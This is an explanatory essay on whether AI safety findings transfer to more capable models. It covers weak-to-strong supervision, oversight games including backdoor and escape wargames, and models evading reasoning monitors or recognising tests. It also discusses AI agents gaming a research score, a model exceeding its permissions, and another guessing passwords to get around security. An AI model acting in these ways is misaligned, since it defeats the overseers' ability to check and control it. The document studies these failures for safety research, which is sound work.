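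*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its problems and fix them. On that description, errors don't shrink by themselves, and the process works only as well as the engineers understand what went wrong. An AI that isn't corrigible also has reasons to interfere with that process.

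People can correct errors only while they can still overrule the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes letting an AI make decisions from trusting an AI that could betray us. A company could let an AI run thousands of experiments on its own and still be able to shut it down, but once people have to trust the AI, they may not be able to undo a bad handover. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) considers it fairly likely that AIs would later hand decisions back. But it points out that even misaligned AIs would worry about whether their successors shared their aims, so such an AI might do excellent alignment research for its own benefit rather than ours.

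Handovers also make sense only if alignment research can keep up. Redwood Research says the effort needed to keep each generation trustworthy could be anything from negligible to ten times the effort needed to make it more capable. If it were ten times, a company could hardly do the work and keep up with its rivals unless its AIs found a way to slow those rivals down.

### Where the predictions differ

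The observations in the table would be more informative than better answers to moral questions, which wouldn't settle the argument because Soares also expects them before a sharp left turn.

| What researchers could observe | Prediction if findings transfer | Prediction if there is a sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to accept shutdown becomes much more capable without further safety training | It mostly still accepts shutdown, or gets worse gradually | It starts to resist, while its beliefs become more accurate |
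| Serious new faults appear | Earlier models had milder versions | Several appear at once, with little warning |
| Developers fix a fault and train a more capable model | The fix still works, perhaps after small changes | The fault returns in a form that is harder to detect |
| A weaker AI checks a stronger one, and both improve equally | It catches about the same share of errors | It catches fewer and fewer |

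Researchers could write down their predictions before testing each new model. Christiano offered to do this with Yudkowsky, and complained that people with such strong intuitions should be able to turn them into forecasts.

Even then, years of successful transfer might not show that findings will keep transferring. Soares admits that on his view, people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. According to a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, progress could remain gradual and predictable until AI can do research on its own, and then jump to superintelligence.

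Continued success should still change people's estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a sharp left turn within ten generations, equally likely at each. After five generations without one, the chance of one in the remaining five should fall from 50 percent to about 33 percent, but the chance of one in the next generation should rise from 5 percent to nearly 7 percent.

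## Experiments on whether safety findings transfer

To check whether a safety finding transfers, researchers can develop a method on one model and try it on a stronger one, or have a weak model supervise a strong one. In the experiments so far, developers have mostly made each new model score better than the last on tests of behaviour. Supervision by weaker judges has worked less well, and developers have lost some of their ability to check what a model is doing.

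### Weak teachers and strong students

In the best-known experiment on weak supervision, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team trained a large model on a much smaller model's labels, including the mistakes (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers, which showed the best it could do.

Each result's score is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered. Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of questions right, and the large one gets 90 percent after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 percent after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half of the gap. A score of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

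The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The students recovered much more of the gap on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
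| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Extra training without labels |

The third task is the closest to real alignment work, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Weak supervision also worked worst on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers improved it.

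The most encouraging result came from the confidence reward, which let a student model keep its own answer when it differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the reward raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The team had developed its methods without experimenting on GPT-4, so this was a fair test of whether a method built on smaller models would work on a larger one.

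The confidence reward works when the strong model can already produce the right answer and the reward only has to elicit it. That is a reasonable assumption for a model that classifies film reviews, but it would be dangerous for a model with harmful aims, because the reward could increase its confidence in the wrong conclusions.

Training for too long on weak labels also hurt the student's accuracy. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives similar limits mathematically, from the quality of the weak model and from overfitting to its labels. But larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a very large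 model.

Burns and colleagues also tested aligning AI in small steps. In chess, they put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest, and each model trained the next. This worked better than one big step, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task. On both kinds of task, a wider gap between teacher and student had not lowered the share recovered, so the team had less to gain from smaller steps.

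The experiment may have been too easy in two ways. The strong models had read a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, but no such text will exist for a skill beyond human ability. A future model may also be very good at predicting what a human judge would say, so it could learn to repeat the judge's errors more readily than the strong models repeated a small model's errors.

### Guards and their opponents

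The student model in these experiments had no incentive to resist its teacher. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case by having language models play games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent working against it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games for every one it loses. Each model had a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings in each game as a guard and as an opponent.

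Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating was 400 points higher than the guard's.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
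| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has a higher rate than the other games, but at this gap its judge is about as accurate as a coin toss, right about half of the time. The rates in the other games fall further as the gap grows.

For some games, the trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters gained no advantage, so a developer could improve oversight by using the best judge it trusts. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped attackers more than guards. The stronger attackers won mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker attackers.

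The 10 percent figure for Backdoor Code is hard to reconcile with the games themselves, in which even the strongest attackers beat the weakest guards only about half of the time. The table's figures come from lines fitted to the results, probably extended to attackers stronger than any the team tested. The opponents were also following instructions to misbehave, and talking about an escape in a wargame is much easier than escaping. The 10 percent is therefore not a sensible estimate of the chance of controlling a real AI.

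The mathematics behind the estimates is useful even if the estimates are wrong, because it shows when small steps help. Suppose an opponent is 800 points ahead of the guard in general ability, but the game favours guards by 600 points, and general ability is worth the same to both sides. The opponent then has a 200-point advantage in a single contest, and the guard wins about 24 percent of the time.

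If three models sit at equal intervals between them, and each becomes a trusted guard once the previous guard has overseen it successfully, every guard faces an opponent only 200 points stronger. With the 600-point advantage, each guard wins about 91 percent of the time, so the chance that all four contests go well is about 68 percent. But if the game doesn't favour guards at all, a single contest across the full gap gives the guard a 1 percent chance, and splitting it into four steps reduces that to 0.3 percent. Small steps are therefore a good plan only for tasks where catching misbehaviour is much easier than getting away with it.

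### AI agents that looked for better methods

Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2023 experiment at OpenAI, returned to the problem at Anthropic as a co-author of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026). In that study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem. They had to train a model with 4 billion parameters, using labels from one with half a billion, again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

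Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so some of their lead probably came from luck and from fitting the test. They also cheated in ways the researchers had not expected. In mathematics, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak model.

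The researchers then tested whether the agents' ideas worked on other kinds of data. The best method, developed on chat data, also worked on mathematics and computer code. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's ability to judge without training, which was much weaker for code.

The most important check used Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had sold to customers, and the company's own training system. The researchers tried a method that had recovered 78 percent of the gap on the small models. On Sonnet 4 it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The method needs the strong model to have its own clear preference between two answers, and on Anthropic's real data those preferences were too weak.

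The transfer failed, but the test was narrow. Wen and colleagues did not try the method that had recovered 97 percent. They also suspect that their way of asking Sonnet 4 for its preferences was too crude, because it made the model choose A or B immediately instead of letting it reason first. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* presents the later experiment on ten known faults as building on this one. The fixes in that experiment carried over to somewhat larger models, though those models were probably still far smaller than Sonnet 4.

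Researchers discover obstacles like faint preferences only by trying a method on a production model, which someone who had left Anthropic could probably no longer do.

### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

Tests can fail to transfer too, because models may learn to recognise them. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run.

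A rise of that size can make a model appear to improve when its behaviour in real use has not changed. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of real tasks but always follows it when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 percent of tests, it will break the rule in 9.8 percent of them. If it recognises 20.6 percent of tests, it will break the rule in 7.9 percent of them, a drop of almost a fifth. Because the rise took place within one training run, a test that works on an early version of a model could mislead researchers about the finished version.

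Evaluation awareness doesn't rise with every new model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported levels that were elevated but lower than in some other recent models. Its main precaution was to make the tests more like real work. The auditors used real software environments and Anthropic's own code, and started from real sessions in which a model would have had a good opportunity to undermine the company. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that evaluation awareness seriously affected its conclusions.

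Readers outside the company have to decide how much to trust that judgement. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of the previous Opus model's system card, praises Anthropic's honesty about the limits of its tests but argues that some of the reassuring verdicts rest on evaluations that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. The critic claims that Anthropic was more confident than its methods justified, but doesn't claim that the model was unsafe.

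A test can also stop being useful when models become too good at it. Anthropic used to give each new model a set of automated research tasks, and if the model failed them, the company could be confident that it couldn't yet speed up AI research dangerously. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. On one, it made code run about 449 times as fast; a 300-fold speedup corresponds to 40 hours of human work.

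Anthropic says these tasks no longer provide evidence that a model falls short of its danger thresholds. It now relies on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of how fast its research is progressing. It publishes few of these measures, for competitive reasons. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was well short of the threshold, and it may be right, but outsiders can't repeat the staff's experience the way they could have repeated the old tasks.

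### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers also use automated monitors to search a model's reasoning notes for signs of trouble. This became harder with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over what it wrote in these notes than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a longer document in which the company called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

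OpenAI based this mostly on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra sometimes succeeded. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. So there is evidence that Astra could hide more than Sol could if it tried, but much less evidence that it does try.

The two findings are hard to separate because monitors help produce the evidence of good behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors caught 90 percent of Sol's misbehaviour, they would have to have caught only about 45 percent of Astra's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely when nobody had told Astra to hide anything, so some of the improvement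 is probably real. But a fall in flags becomes weaker evidence of better behaviour as monitorability declines further.

Other companies could make this problem worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about rivals copying its reported design and taking it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

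### Methods that kept working

Some interpretability methods have moved from research into products. Anthropic screens all of Opus 5's traffic for harmful hacking with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate AI model examines it, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic had already used this system with Claude Fable 5 and made one deliberate change for Opus 5, to let customers look for security flaws in source code.

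That success is useful because a probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. But it is limited evidence that probes transfer to stronger systems, since Anthropic considers Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. Recognising that a user wants help with hacking is also probably much easier than recognising that a model has a secret aim, because developers have many examples of hacking to train a probe on but no confirmed examples of a frontier model's secret long-term plan.

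Researchers have used other interpretability methods to investigate particular problems in large models. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes several that Anthropic tried, including sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Researchers first developed sparse autoencoders on much smaller models. Anthropic also examined Opus 5's internal activity when it assessed how far to trust its own alignment tests. These methods evidently still produce useful results on large models, though they may not find every serious fault.

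Old findings can also be useful as parts of new methods. One of the best methods that Claude agents found in the weak-to-strong experiment recovered 93 percent of the gap. It began with an existing technique for finding a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, and the agents added several steps. The technique would still have been useful to them years later even if its inventor had left the field.

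Training has produced the largest improvements. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Anthropic found in an automated audit that Opus 5 was its best-behaved model so far, ahead of Opus 4.8 and the more powerful Mythos 5.

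Both companies did more than apply an old method to a new model. OpenAI says it changed Astra's training at many points, from the initial training data to how it later graded the model's answers. These results therefore support the optimists' claim that researchers learn enough from one model to train the next one better. They provide little evidence about whether good behaviour would survive a large gain in ability without further safety training, which Nate Soares doubts.

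The improvement didn't last long at OpenAI either. Within a month of releasing Astra, the company shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for almost the same fault that Astra had seemed free of. The tests may have been different, so the new model wasn't necessarily worse than Sol. But one model's perfect score didn't guarantee that the next would do as well, even at the same company a few weeks later.

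### Better behaviour and higher risk

Anthropic publishes an overall rating of the risk that its models will cause serious harm by acting against people's wishes. In February 2026, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 rated this risk very low but not negligible. Starting with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, the company has rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. It gave the same rating for Opus 4.8 and, in July, for Opus 5. It also rated the risk for Claude Sonnet 5 very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

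The risk rating didn't fall when Opus 5 behaved better than its predecessors, because the rating also reflects what a model could do if it misbehaved. In tests of whether models can carry out a harmful task without anyone noticing, Opus 5 succeeded more often than some recent models but less often than Mythos Preview. When used inside the company, it also occasionally tried to get around security restrictions to finish a task. One early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

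Such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses that Anthropic monitored, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. At that rate, a model that gives a million responses a day could make up to 100 attempts daily. Anthropic doesn't consider the attempts a significant risk, because the model was trying to do what the user had asked rather than pursuing an aim of its own.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising. He also warns against treating the absence of a disaster as strong evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic's ratings are consistent with his view but too coarse to confirm it, because almost everything that happened between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 fell within "very low". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that listed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "low" when the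 rating in the full assessment was "very low". A reader who hadn't seen the correction could easily have mistaken the error for a real change in risk.

Events outside the tests also affected Anthropic's confidence. In the system card for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had presumably not learned everything it needed from its tests, since these incidents led it to revise its view.

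### Results that nobody publishes

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products. Anthropic ran most of Opus 5's evaluations itself, although outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, ran some. A company can give too favourable an impression without lying, by choosing which tests to run, which earlier model to compare against and which results to report.

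Failed transfers are especially likely to go unpublished. Suppose companies try 20 safety methods on larger models and five work. If they publish all five successes but only five of the 15 failures, readers will think half of such methods transfer, when only a quarter do. Companies do publish some unfavorable results, such as the null result on Sonnet 4 and the decline in Astra's monitorability. These results deserve more trust than favorable ones because companies had less to gain from publishing them.

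| Source | Finding or method, and where it came from | Stronger system | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Confidence reward, developed on smaller models | GPT-4 | Share of the gap recovered on language tasks | Held: nearly 80% |
| Burns and colleagues | Plain training on a weaker model's labels | Larger models in the GPT-4 family | Share of the gap recovered on chatbot preferences | Weak: about 10% |
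| Engels and colleagues | Oversight by a weaker guard | Opponents 400 points stronger | Estimated success in four games | Weak: 9.4 to 13.5%, and near chance in debate |
| Wen and colleagues | A method Claude found on a 4-billion-parameter model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Score on chat preferences | Failed: half a point, within noise |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Tests of an early version of a model | Later versions in the same training run | Evaluation awareness | Tests weakened: awareness rose from 2 to 20.6% |
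| OpenAI | Monitoring of written reasoning, as used on GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | How well monitors detect misbehaviour | Weakened |
| OpenAI | Training to stay within permission, revised since GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of runs that went beyond the authorised target | Improved: from 48% to 0%, but GPT-6.1 Astra was unreliable |
| Anthropic | Probe for harmful hacking, used with Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5, which is no more capable overall | Whether the company could keep using it | Held, with one deliberate change |
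| Anthropic | Research tasks that earlier models failed | Claude Opus 5 | Whether the tasks can rule out dangerous ability | Failed: it passed all but two |

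## Models of whether safety research keeps pace

A safety field can lose ground because its researchers leave or because its old findings stop holding. A simple model illustrates how the two losses combine, using only invented numbers.

### A stock of findings

Suppose safety researchers make *f* new findings during each generation of AI models, and a fraction *r* of their older findings still holds when the next generation arrives. The stock of usable findings is then *r* times the old stock, plus *f*. It stops changing when it reaches *f*/(1 − *r*), where new findings replace the ones that stop working. With 100 new findings per generation and half of the old ones still holding, the stock settles at 200.

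If departures cut new findings to 80 per generation, the stock falls to 180 after one generation, 170 after two and eventually 160. But if researchers could raise the surviving share from 0.5 to 0.6, 80 new findings would be enough to bring the stock back to 200.

| New findings per generation | Stock if 50% survive | Stock if 60% survive | Stock if 80% survive | Stock if 90% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
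| 100 | 200 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 160 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 50 | 100 | 125 | 250 | 500 |

Improving transfer helps more when transfer is already high. Raising it from 50 to 60 percent increases the stock by a quarter, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent doubles the stock.

The bottom row could equally describe a field that has lost half its output to departures or one that has lost nobody but has half as much time between generations. Faster capability research can therefore harm safety more than a large wave of resignations, unless AI speeds up safety research as well.

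The model's biggest simplification is to treat all findings as equal. A company with 200 working findings may still lack the one needed to detect a dangerous AI model. The model also assumes that a fixed stock of usable findings is enough. If each generation needed 10 percent more usable findings than the last, output would have to grow by 10 percent per generation. A field growing by 21 percent a year could keep up with a new generation every six months if its output grew as fast as its headcount.

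The quantities *f* and *r* are also not independent. The person who built a method is often the best person to adapt it to a new model, so one departure could lower both. Nobody has measured *r*, since the published experiments on transfer each tested only a few methods.

### Gan's model of one company

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan models one company's progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. This takes 18 months with the baseline split of computing power, which gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

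Capability, *F*, runs from 0 to 1 and rises at this pace:

φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

Here *K* is the company's total computing power, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(*F*) is how much the current AI model helps with research, which Gan assumes grows tenfold over the period. The exponent ε is one half, so a company that halves *x* still moves at about 71 percent of its old pace. Because its total computing power doubles every six months, it finishes only about four months late.

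The model has two kinds of risk. Risk per month comes from having a capable AI system in use, since each month gives it more opportunities to act against its developers. Risk per step comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. A company that moves more slowly takes the same steps but spends more months exposed to the monthly risk. Safety knowledge, *S*, multiplies both risks by e^(−*S*). In the baseline, a year of safety research at the 5 percent share reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

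Safety knowledge gained early protects more because it lowers every later risk, whereas a discovery in month 17 helps only at the very end. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale, which a company at full speed crosses in about three months. Customers also lose less when safety research takes some of their share early on, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then.

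Gan then asks what a regulator could achieve if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Capability research keeps its 50 percent throughout.

| Use of computing power | Catastrophe probability, if 75% at full speed | Catastrophe probability, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to safety throughout | 75% | 25% |
| About 15% to safety throughout | 58% | 16% |
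| Over a third to safety at first, falling to 5% halfway up the capability scale | 51% | 14% |

The last two rows cost customers the same amount, so the difference between them comes from timing alone.

These percentages follow from assumed inputs and are not estimates of the real danger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offered the 18 months and the 75 percent only "for the sake of example". In the same example, the risk is 40 percent under good regulation. Gan therefore assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent, and used that assumption to set how productive safety research is. This means the model assumes from the start that a year of safety research greatly reduces the risk. If Gan had assumed that the pause would cut the probability only to 50 percent, the best front-loaded plan would have left it at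 58 percent instead of 51.

The baseline also assumes perfect transfer. In one variation, the earliest safety knowledge loses half its protection by the end of the period, like an *r* of 0.5 spread over the whole 18 months. The probability at full speed then rises from 75 to 87 percent, and a constant extra share for safety lowers it only to 77 percent.

### Adding departures to the model

The model has no term for researchers. Progress in both safety and capabilities depends on computing power, the current level of capability and the passage of time, so the equations would be the same if every safety researcher left.

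One way to model departures is as a fall in what each side achieves with the same computing power. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), varies the productivity of safety research in this way, though not with departures in mind. The second row below is Gan's result, and the last two follow from the same equations.

| What departures do | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
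|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 75% |
| Cut the productivity of safety research by a quarter | 18 months | 86% |
| Cut the productivity of capability research by a quarter | 21 months | about 68% |
| Cut both by a quarter | 21 months | about 81% |

Equal losses in safety and capability research make the outcome worse. Safety researchers work at three quarters of their old rate for 21.4 months, which adds up to 16 months of work at the old rate instead of 18. Capability research doesn't slow down enough to compensate, because the company keeps adding chips.

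A quarter is a very large loss, and safety and capability research are unlikely to lose equal shares. Safety research is much smaller, so the same number of departures takes a larger share of it. The table also assumes that output falls in proportion to some measure of lost talent, which is a guess for both kinds of research.

### A proposal to fix the shares

Gan's question about computing power came from a proposal by the AI Futures Project. The group suggests that once AI can fully automate coding, the US government could require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

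Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal mostly doesn't require them to. Instead, companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if it all went to capability research, and raise it once the system worked.

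Publication also has a drawback for safety research. A company won't want its most valuable code to leak, so its safety researchers might have to work with a system less like the real one. That would weaken the main advantage of doing safety research inside a frontier company.

Putting the proposed shares into Gan's equations from the start of the period gives a catastrophe probability of about 12 percent, with the final level of capability arriving in month 33. The AI Futures Project expects some safety research to advance capabilities too, and its projections treat this as adding the equivalent of another 5 percent to capability research. With that addition, the probability is about 19 percent and the final level arrives in month 28. Both results depend on Gan's assumption that safety research is productive. The slower case takes 15 months longer than full speed. The group thinks China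 would need only about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so that case might work only if Chinese companies slowed down too.

Besides fixed shares, the proposal includes three other options: a temporary pause, a ban on doing AI research with models less than about nine months old, and a ceiling on each company's risk, which outside assessors would estimate. The group thinks the ceiling would be best if done well, partly because fixed shares gain most of their extra time at low levels of capability. The group would prefer to slow down late, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with alignment.

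Gan comes closer to the opposite advice, that safety spending should come early. In Gan's model, when slowing capability research is also worthwhile, most of the slowdown should happen near the start. An early delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each later capability level, and it prolongs exposure only to AI models that are still fairly safe.

The disagreement is largely about how useful AI will be to safety researchers. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research achieves as much with weak AI as with strong AI. Gan calculates that safety's share could grow relative to the customers' share only if the productivity of safety research rose more than 3.16-fold over the period. The AI Futures Project could easily be right if automated researchers make safety work ten times as productive near the end, but Gan's timing looks better if they speed up only the parts that a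 program can score.

### Companies that race

In the one-company model, a regulator makes every decision. In Gan's racing model, three identical companies each choose a fixed share of computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but each considers only its own loss. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

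When the three companies race, each gives half of its computing power to capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that set the best share for the three together, each would give 0.06 percent, the period would last 69 months and the probability would be 6 percent. Gan chose the value of a lead to make racing companies pick 50 percent, so the model doesn't predict the speed of the race.

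The companies offset part of any safety gain by racing faster. If safety research became a quarter more productive and nobody changed pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with less danger left to remove, the companies gain less from waiting another month, so they raise their capability share from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the gain. This gives some support to safety researchers who worry that their work speeds up the race, although most of the benefit remains.

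Losing safety researchers also does more harm when companies are racing. When safety research becomes a quarter less productive, a month of delay yields too little knowledge to justify falling behind rivals. The companies raise their capability share to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability reaches 89 percent instead of 86. Gan holds the safety share at 5 percent throughout, so the model can't show whether companies would also change how much they spend on safety.

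People who leave to found another frontier company add a competitor to the race, and in Gan's model this leads each company to put more into capability research. With two companies, each gives 11 percent to capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, the figures are 50 and 75 percent, and with four they are 95 and 81 percent. The risk rises even though Gan assumes that an extra company adds no danger unless it changes how fast the others go. This result counts against founding a rival, as Amodei's group did, but the model treats all companies as identical and so ignores any extra care the new one takes.

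A single cautious company helps somewhat. If one of the three slows to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent and the probability falls to 57 percent. That reduction is a little over a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the same conflict more simply. As Gan describes it, their companies decide once how to divide their resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more companies moves resources towards speed. In both models, competition favours speed, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let companies neglect safety directly, which Gan's racing model rules out, and they divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas Gan gives each new company its own chips.

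### When standing still is also dangerous

By Gan's account, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still is also risky. Suppose some level of technology carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month until people move beyond it. The total risk is about 10 percent if they pass through that level in 10 months and about 18 percent if they take 20.

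Gan's equations allow for this, since a slower company spends more months exposed at every level. Under the baseline inputs, however, the safety knowledge gained from one more month of delay outweighs the added exposure by about four to one. This result depends on how productive safety research is. At one of the allocations Gan examines, slowing capability research would increase the danger if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, because the added exposure would outweigh the knowledge gained.

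Anyone who wants to slow AI down has a reason to care about keeping safety researchers. A slowdown helps mainly because people use the extra time, and a safety field that had lost most of its ability could do little with it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model technology as a single path along which society moves faster or slower. Gan also lets a regulator choose the direction of technology by moving computing power from capabilities to safety, which is a numerical version of Bostrom's differential technological development. Someone could accept that stagnation is dangerous and still want a larger share of computing power to go to safety.

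Economists also disagree about when to spend on safety. In growth models by Charles Jones and by Aschenbrenner, a society can shift effort towards safety as it grows richer, because people value extra consumption less once they have plenty. Gan instead finds a case for spending early, partly by giving customer services the same weight at every date and partly by assuming that the danger ends after the 18 months. If catastrophe could still happen long afterwards, that case would be weaker but, in Gan's calculations, would not disappear.

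### Results that survive other assumptions

Gan's case for early safety spending holds up well under different assumptions about danger. Front-loading beats spending a constant share whether more of the risk comes per month or per step, whether it comes early or late, and whether the risk at full speed is 5 percent or 90 percent. The benefit ranges from half a percentage point to more than eight.

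Racing also stays faster than the common rule across a wide range of cases, but Gan's explanation for this is less certain. At 75 percent, removing the prize for arriving early closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies already counted the full danger of their own research, removing the prize would close only another 39 percent of the original gap. The prize and the failure to count the full danger each make the other more harmful, so the prize's share of the race can't be given as a single figure. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, companies would choose to move very fast even without a prize.

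Gan's advice on who should give up computing power is the least stable. The baseline advice is to take it from customers if they can use all the freed computing power once the period ends, because slowing capability research would delay services they value. When capability research uses more than about 64 percent of the company's computing power, the advice is to take it from that research instead. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts for 2026 as suggesting, but not proving, a higher share.

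Most of the quantities that matter for keeping pace are unmeasured:

| Quantity | What Gan assumes | What happens if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| How well safety knowledge transfers | It keeps all of its value | If early knowledge loses half of its protection by the end, the probability at full speed is 87% instead of 75% |
| How productive safety research is | A 12-month pause at the start cuts the probability from 75% to 40% | At half that productivity, the probability at full speed is 94% |
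| How much safety learning needs its own computing power | Half | If less does, extra computing power for safety buys less |
| How much danger comes per month and how much per step | Half of each | If more comes per month, slowing down helps less |
| How much a lead is worth | One year multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.5 | If a lead counts half as much, racing companies carry a 49% probability |
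| How much researchers contribute | No term for them | Unknown |

Companies could measure some of these fairly easily. A company could roughly estimate *r* within a generation or two by rerunning its old safety experiments on each new model and counting how many results still held. It could also compare what its safety teams produced before and after people left. How the danger divides between months and steps is much harder to measure, because it concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened.
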